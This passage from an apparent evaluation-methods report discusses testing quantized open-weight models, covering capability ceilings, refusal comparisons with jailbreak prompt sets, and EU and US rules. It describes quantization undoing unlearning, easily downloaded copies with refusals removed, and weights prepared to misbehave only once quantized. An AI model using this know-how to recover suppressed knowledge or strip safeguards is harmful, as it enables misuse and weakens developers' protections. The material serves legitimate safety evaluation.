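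Speed doesn't explain the 8-bit build's other two extra successes, which would have fitted within the limit at either speed. On the six easier tasks, the original did better, with 17 successes in 18 runs against 13, so both builds solved 21 of 30 overall. The experiment shows why a capability ceiling needs a stated budget of time and hardware. An attacker with a deadline and one graphics card may get more from a faster build, but one who can wait or rent more hardware has less reason to give up precision.

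Improving the scaffold can raise a model's performance more than changing its quantization format. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, found that a 7-billion-parameter model's results stayed level within the noise from 8 bits down to 3. Letting the model retry a malformed step once raised its success rate at 8 bits from 44.8% to 56.7%. The same change did not help an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 or 3 bits.

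Quantizing a model below about 4 bits can severely reduce its performance on long tasks while its scores on short tests stay close to normal. Kim reports that a 3-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME problems, against 97.7% for the original, but solved 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. The published builds at or below 3 bits solved at most 72% as many.

Kim's own quantizer did much better. Its 3-bit build solved 47 of the 113 tasks, compared with 44 for the original model in the same setup. The quantizer tunes its rounding on text the original model wrote while working as an agent, whereas many others use short web passages. Kim works for the company that released the quantizer, and the rival builds' figures come from Unsloth's tests with a different scaffold, so an independent comparison would be useful. If the result holds, a low bit width alone won't be enough reason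 to exclude a build from the search for the model's maximum capability.

The original is still the best single build to start with when estimating a capability ceiling. Most 4-bit builds in these studies performed about as well or somewhat worse, and none gave strong evidence of greater underlying ability. If an evaluator can run only a 4-bit build, its score is still a valid lower bound on the ceiling, but the evidence is too mixed to support a standard correction that would turn it into an upper bound.

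### Knowledge that returns after quantization

Testing only the original model is not enough if it has undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as a copyrighted book or dangerous technical information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, found that quantization could undo much of the forgetting. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after simple 4-bit rounding.

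Quantization can undo unlearning when unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose a 4-bit format has steps of 0.010 and unlearning lowers one weight from 0.031 to 0.026. The two values differ at 16 bits, but both round to 0.030 at 4 bits. If this happens to enough of the changed weights, the quantized model ends up close to a quantized copy of the model before unlearning. An 8-bit format with steps 16 times finer would preserve the change in this example.

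One method in the 2024 study seemed to forget everything even at 4 bits only because it had ruined the model's general usefulness. Later results show that among methods that leave a working model, the amount of knowledge that returns after quantization varies. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) retested several of these methods with four measures of remaining knowledge. After 4-bit quantization, one measure rose from 0 to 71.27 for SimNPO, while all four fell for RMU. However, RMU had left more of the knowledge in place at full precision, so its stability under quantization does not make it the more thorough method.

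Quantization is an unusually easy way to recover suppressed knowledge because it requires no specialist data, training or clever prompts. A person could even do it by accident while trying to fit the model on a laptop. If a developer relies on unlearning to keep a model below a danger threshold, evaluators need to test common 4-bit builds as well as the original model for the unlearned material. This concern does not apply in the same way to the biology texts that OpenAI left out of gpt-oss's training data, since quantization can't restore material the model never learned.

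Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly only once quantized.

### The value of refusal tests

One view is that refusal tests of open-weight models are worthless as evidence about determined misusers. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost nothing, and CAISI (2026) warns in its summary for GLM-5.2 that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Altered copies are easy to find. In a July 2026 commentary, the Combating Terrorism Center described a pilot benchmark that found almost no guardrails left in open-weight models altered to remove refusals. If the set *C* includes such copies, a high refusal rate in the original is not useful evidence about the floor.

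Others point out that most users are not determined to misuse a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it also warns about highly motivated malicious actors. Lack of skill offers little protection once people can download copies with the safeguards already removed. Lack of incentive may protect more, because someone who asks a harmful question on impulse may give up after a refusal instead of looking for another model. Refusal tests also show how the model behaves by default when a company builds an ordinary product on it.

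The disagreement depends largely on how many harmful requests go to altered copies. Let *h* be that share, and suppose the altered copies refuse nothing. If the unaltered model refuses a fraction *r* of harmful requests, the overall share that receives an answer is

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*).

Raising *r* from 95% to 99% lowers the overall share from 14.5% to 10.9% when *h* = 10%, but only from 90.5% to 90.1% when *h* = 90%. Nobody seems to have measured *h*, and it probably differs between subjects. The formula also counts every request equally, although a single successful attack could do more harm than thousands of offensive jokes. A refusal test can therefore be useful for judging everyday misuse and still deserve almost no weight in judging catastrophic risk.

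For a release decision, developers could measure and report how much training, data and expertise it takes to remove a model's refusals, and how much capability the model loses in the process. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats resistance to this kind of tampering as a target for worst-case tests, though it says that current safeguards usually fail them. Studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that the choice of training data strongly affects how well adversarial fine-tuning works, so a single failed attempt would be weak evidence of resistance. Testers would have to try several datasets and methods before concluding that a particular attacker could not remove the refusals.

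## Planning the runs and reporting the configuration

Few evaluators have the resources to run every test on every build. Under the plan below, they run the resource-intensive capability tests on one configuration and use less intensive tests to check whether common builds behave differently from the original.

### A plan for a 30-billion-parameter model

In this invented example, a developer has released a 30-billion-parameter model in BF16. The evaluator can run the original on a rented server, but most home users need a 4-bit build. The evaluator selects three common configurations: the file that Ollama downloads by default, the most downloaded build from another quantizer, and one hosted endpoint.

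The full capability battery uses the strongest practical configuration, which here means the BF16 weights with refusals removed, good tools and the highest reasoning level. The evaluator first checks on GPQA-Diamond that removing the refusals hasn't damaged the model. The cyber tests are ExploitBench's 41 tasks and the 285 capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

| Part of the plan | Configurations | Items per run | Runs | Total |
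|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Setup check | Released BF16, altered BF16 | 198 questions | 2 | 396 replies |
| Full battery, cyber | Altered BF16 | 326 tasks | 3 | 978 agent runs |
| Full battery, biology | Altered BF16 | 300 questions | 4 | 1,200 replies |
| Refusal comparison | Original, 8-bit build, three common builds | 1,200 prompts | 7 | 8,400 replies |
| Short check, questions | Three common builds | 198 questions | 3 | 594 replies |
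| Short check, agent tasks | Released BF16, three common builds | 40 tasks | 8 | 320 agent runs |

The total is 10,590 replies and 1,298 agent runs. If a reply averages 2,000 tokens and an agent run 100,000, the agent runs produce 86% of the tokens. Also running the cyber battery on the three common builds would add 2,934 agent runs and roughly triple the token count. Refusal prompts use far fewer tokens, so the evaluator can send all of them to every build.

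Each refusal run has 640 jailbreak prompts, 300 plainly harmful requests and 260 harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. At 18% label churn, 640 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point shift or to show that a build is equivalent within 5 points. The plainly harmful requests will probably reveal less about differences between builds. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B, a model of similar size, refused 98% of such requests in every quantized build, even at 1.13 bits per weight.

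The seven refusal runs are:

- the released BF16 weights in Ollama, twice, with a restart in between to measure the noise
- the released BF16 weights in vLLM, as a reference for the hosted endpoint
- an 8-bit build in Ollama
- the default 4-bit build in Ollama
- the other quantizer's build in Ollama
- the hosted endpoint, with the host's permission if its terms forbid harmful prompts

The evaluator runs the common builds with the template and default settings that come with them, because those are what users get. A difference from the original could then come from the template instead of the rounding, but the evaluator needs to separate the two causes only if a difference appears.

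A person should label the jailbreak pairs on which the judge's two labels differ (about 115 per build at 18% churn) and a random 100 of the pairs on which the two labels match. For three builds, that is 645 pairs, or 1,290 replies, which would take about 21.5 hours at one minute per reply.

The short capability check can reveal a broken build but not a small loss in capability. Each configuration gets 80 agent runs (40 tasks, twice each). At a success rate of 40%, the standard error of the difference between two configurations is about 8 points. The evaluator should also count invalid tool calls, since Jang and colleagues found a case in which these nearly doubled while the final score hardly changed. Choosing the 40 tasks at random avoids favoring a build that happened to do well on certain tasks before.

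This plan can't support a claim about social bias. Ferrara estimates that measuring how compression changes bias in a single model family would take several hundred to over a thousand paired prompts per build.

### Results that call for a fuller test

The evaluator should fix these rules before seeing any results.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| On the jailbreak prompts, the 90% interval for a build's shift extends beyond 5 points in either direction | Send 640 new prompts to the build and the original, and analyze them separately |
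| The new prompts also show a shift | Repeat the test with the original's template, then measure refusals by topic and language |
| A build gives at least six more harmful answers than the original to the plainly harmful requests, after a person has checked them | Send 1,000 new plainly harmful requests to both |
| A common build beats the released BF16 version by 15 points or more on the agent tasks | Run the full cyber battery on that build |
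| A common build scores 15 points lower, or makes twice as many invalid tool calls | Check the template and output limit, then run the full battery before making any claim about that build's capability |
| The developer used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge | Run the biology questions on every common build |

With 640 prompts, a build whose refusal rate has not changed still has about a 20% chance of failing the equivalence test. If the three results were independent, at least one of three unchanged builds would fail about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The evaluator should therefore reserve enough budget for at least 1,280 more replies, which would allow one build and its original to be tested on 640 new prompts.

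The limit of six harmful answers is deliberately low. If six prompts change and quantization has no net effect, the chance that all six change towards compliance is 1 in 64. That isn't strong evidence when several builds are tested, but it justifies generating another 2,000 replies, which takes little compute.

If the budget shrinks, the evaluator can give each cyber task one attempt instead of three. This saves 652 agent runs, half of the total, but the evaluator won't know how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts.

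### A reporting checklist

Readers should be able to tell from the published report exactly which build produced each result. The example entries below are for the invented model's default 4-bit build.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| File hash | SHA-256 of the weight file, with its source and download date |
| Format and measured bits per weight | Q4_K_M; 18.5 GB for 30 billion weights, or 4.93 bits per weight |
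| Quantizer and version | Name of the uploader; llama.cpp's *quantize* tool and its build number |
| Calibration data | None, or the name, language and size of the sample text |
| Serving software | Ollama and its version; graphics card; number formats of the activations and working memory |
| Template | The one in the file, unchanged; no system prompt |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, one reply per prompt |
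| Token budget | 16,000 tokens of context, at most 4,000 per reply, reasoning on; 3% of replies reached the limit |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on; no external filters |
| Altered weights | Used in the capability battery; not in the refusal tests |

The hash identifies the weights but not the whole configuration, because software can replace the template stored in a file or change the precision of the calculations. An evaluator can't hash the weights behind a hosted endpoint, so the entry for that endpoint should give the host, the endpoint's exact name, the dates of testing and whatever the host discloses. Writing "not disclosed" for the rest is useful because readers then know that nobody can reproduce that part.

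CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example for several of these items, but its description of the inference setup omits the file hash and the name of the serving software.

### Ferrara's argument and the factor of 3 to 14

In his August 2026 article, Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build tested. He therefore wants evaluations to name the precision and configuration, which would take very little effort. He also wants certification tests to include open-ended questions in several languages, because refusal and multiple-choice tests missed the stereotypes in his models' longer answers. He argues that better quantization won't fix this by itself, because the sample text used to determine where to keep precision is chosen to preserve capability.

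Measurements in Ferrara's paper contradict the article's further claim that precision labels understate how much a build has been compressed by a factor of 3 to 14. For each build, he divided the total storage for the weights by the number of parameters. The last two columns below follow from his figures. The table omits one build with three-valued weights, whose label doesn't state a number of bits.

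| Build | Label | Measured bits per weight | Measured above label | Reduction from 16 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 5.235 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 4.901 | 23% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.789 | 39% | 5.7 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.220 | 11% | 7.2 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Bonsai Q1_0 | 1 | 1.128 | 13% | 14.2 times |

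The factor of 3 to 14 is the total reduction from 16 bits, not an error in the labels. The labels are off by 11% to about 40%, and they overstate the compression. A "4-bit" build, for example, uses about 5 bits per weight. The paper's text is inconsistent about the direction of this error, but its table is clear.

The measured figure is still worth reporting because it differs by 26% between two builds with the same IQ2_XXS label. The difference arises because quantizers keep different parts of each model at higher precision. In the Qwen build, one large group of weights averages 2.14 bits per weight, the attention layers 3.55 and the output layer 4.53.

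The mistake doesn't undermine Ferrara's main argument, which requires only that the build people use differs from the one evaluators tested. But his principle is too strict if it means results never carry over from one build to another. A build that passes the refusal comparison above probably refuses that kind of prompt at a rate within 5 points of the original's. Without such comparisons, every file a volunteer uploads would need its own full evaluation.

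The evidence that compression increases bias is mixed. On one test, an independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. On another, the share of biased answers rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, far more than sampling error would explain. Both tests compared only quantized builds, so they don't show how much more biased a 4-bit build is than its unquantized original. Ferrara also treats the trend as unsettled.

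### Rewriting two claims

Suppose the evaluator's draft says, "The model refuses most jailbreaks." This appears to cover every build, language and user. A version limited to the evidence would be:

In English tests in November 2026, Ollama's default build (Q4_K_M, 4.93 bits per weight) refused 506 of 640 jailbreak prompts, and the BF16 original refused 512. The default build's refusal rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, and the 90% interval for the difference (−3.6 to +1.8) was within the 5-point margin set beforehand. These results do not cover other builds, other languages, or copies modified to remove refusals.

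The interval assumes that 58 prompts changed from refused to answered and 52 from answered to refused. Readers can use the counts to check the calculation and the original's result to see that the build is not unusual.

The draft also says, "The model cannot develop working browser exploits." The evidence supports a narrower claim:

With refusals removed, the BF16 version produced no complete exploit for any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, given three attempts per flaw and up to 300 messages per attempt. This result is compatible with success on up to 7% of similar flaws. The evaluators did not train the model on exploit development, so the result does not cover attackers who would train it that way.

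The 7% is the per-task success rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of failing all 41 independent tasks (1 − 0.05^(1/41)). It applies to flaws like those in the test, with three attempts at each. The report should also describe the tools the model had.

### EU rules on testing and modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. A provider is normally the developer. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A 30-billion-parameter model would therefore reach the threshold at

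10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 56 trillion tokens,

so many models of this size may fall below it.

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter does not mention quantization or number formats, but for risk assessment, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions that are "used widely". These correspond roughly to the original, the worst case and common deployments.

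The Code also covers serving settings in general terms. Before release, a developer that has signed it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The report must describe the available versions and their different risks, explain how the developer ran the evaluations, and compare scores across versions and "evaluation settings". Number format would count as an evaluation setting, but no measure requires developers to state it. The public may see only a summary of the report.

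It is unclear whether a volunteer's 4-bit copy counts as a version of the model. The Code defines "use" as use by the developer "or other actors", which supports counting a popular copy, but no measure expressly requires developers to test files that other people made. Developers do have to update their reports when they have reason to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Evidence that the most popular 4-bit copy refuses far less than the original could be such a reason if the case relied on refusals.

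Someone who quantizes a model will rarely become its provider under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes the provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

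Ordinary quantization uses far less compute than these limits. If training the 30-billion-parameter model took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²³. Running 500,000 tokens of calibration text through the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10¹⁶ in total, which is about one 11-millionth of the threshold. Editing the weights to remove refusals also takes little compute, but it can increase the risk of misuse much more than quantization does. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which third-party copies need testing.

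If a modification did cross the threshold, the modifier of a model with systemic risk would have to meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For other models, the modifier's obligations, such as documenting training data, would cover only the modification.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), a developer's own later work on a model, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. By that reasoning, a 4-bit build that Google makes from Gemma remains Google's responsibility. It is less clear who is responsible for a volunteer's copy of the same model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the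 guidelines.

### American guidance and state laws

NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to run tests. In the January 2025 version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute addresses most of its recommendations to original developers but also describes the roles of others. People who adapt or deploy a model can start from the developer's information when managing the risks of their own version. Hosting platforms can set terms of service and watch for misuse, and outside evaluators can add their own tests. The section on these roles doesn't mention quantization or number formats, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing a third party's 4-bit copy.

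NIST also has a draft on benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. CAISI writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the draft is meant to encourage valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations through voluntary adoption. Because adoption is voluntary, the draft doesn't require anyone to test third-party builds either.

Ferrara names California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act as examples of governance that increasingly relies on model evaluations, but he cites no provision about precision. Anyone who wants to rely on SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act should check whether the law's definition of a model covers modified copies, whether its duties extend to people who modify a model, and whether a developer's published assessment must state the configuration.

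### Sharing the work

When no one has a clear legal duty to test a 4-bit copy, the people with the best reason to test it are those who make claims about it or build products on it. A basic refusal comparison for one build takes 2,400 replies, 1,200 from the build and 1,200 from the original. Running the original again to measure the noise takes another 1,200. A quantizer with a popular repository could probably run all of this before uploading a file. Developers could reduce the work by publishing the original's replies to a fixed set of prompts, along with the software and settings, so that each quantizer would need to run only the new build.
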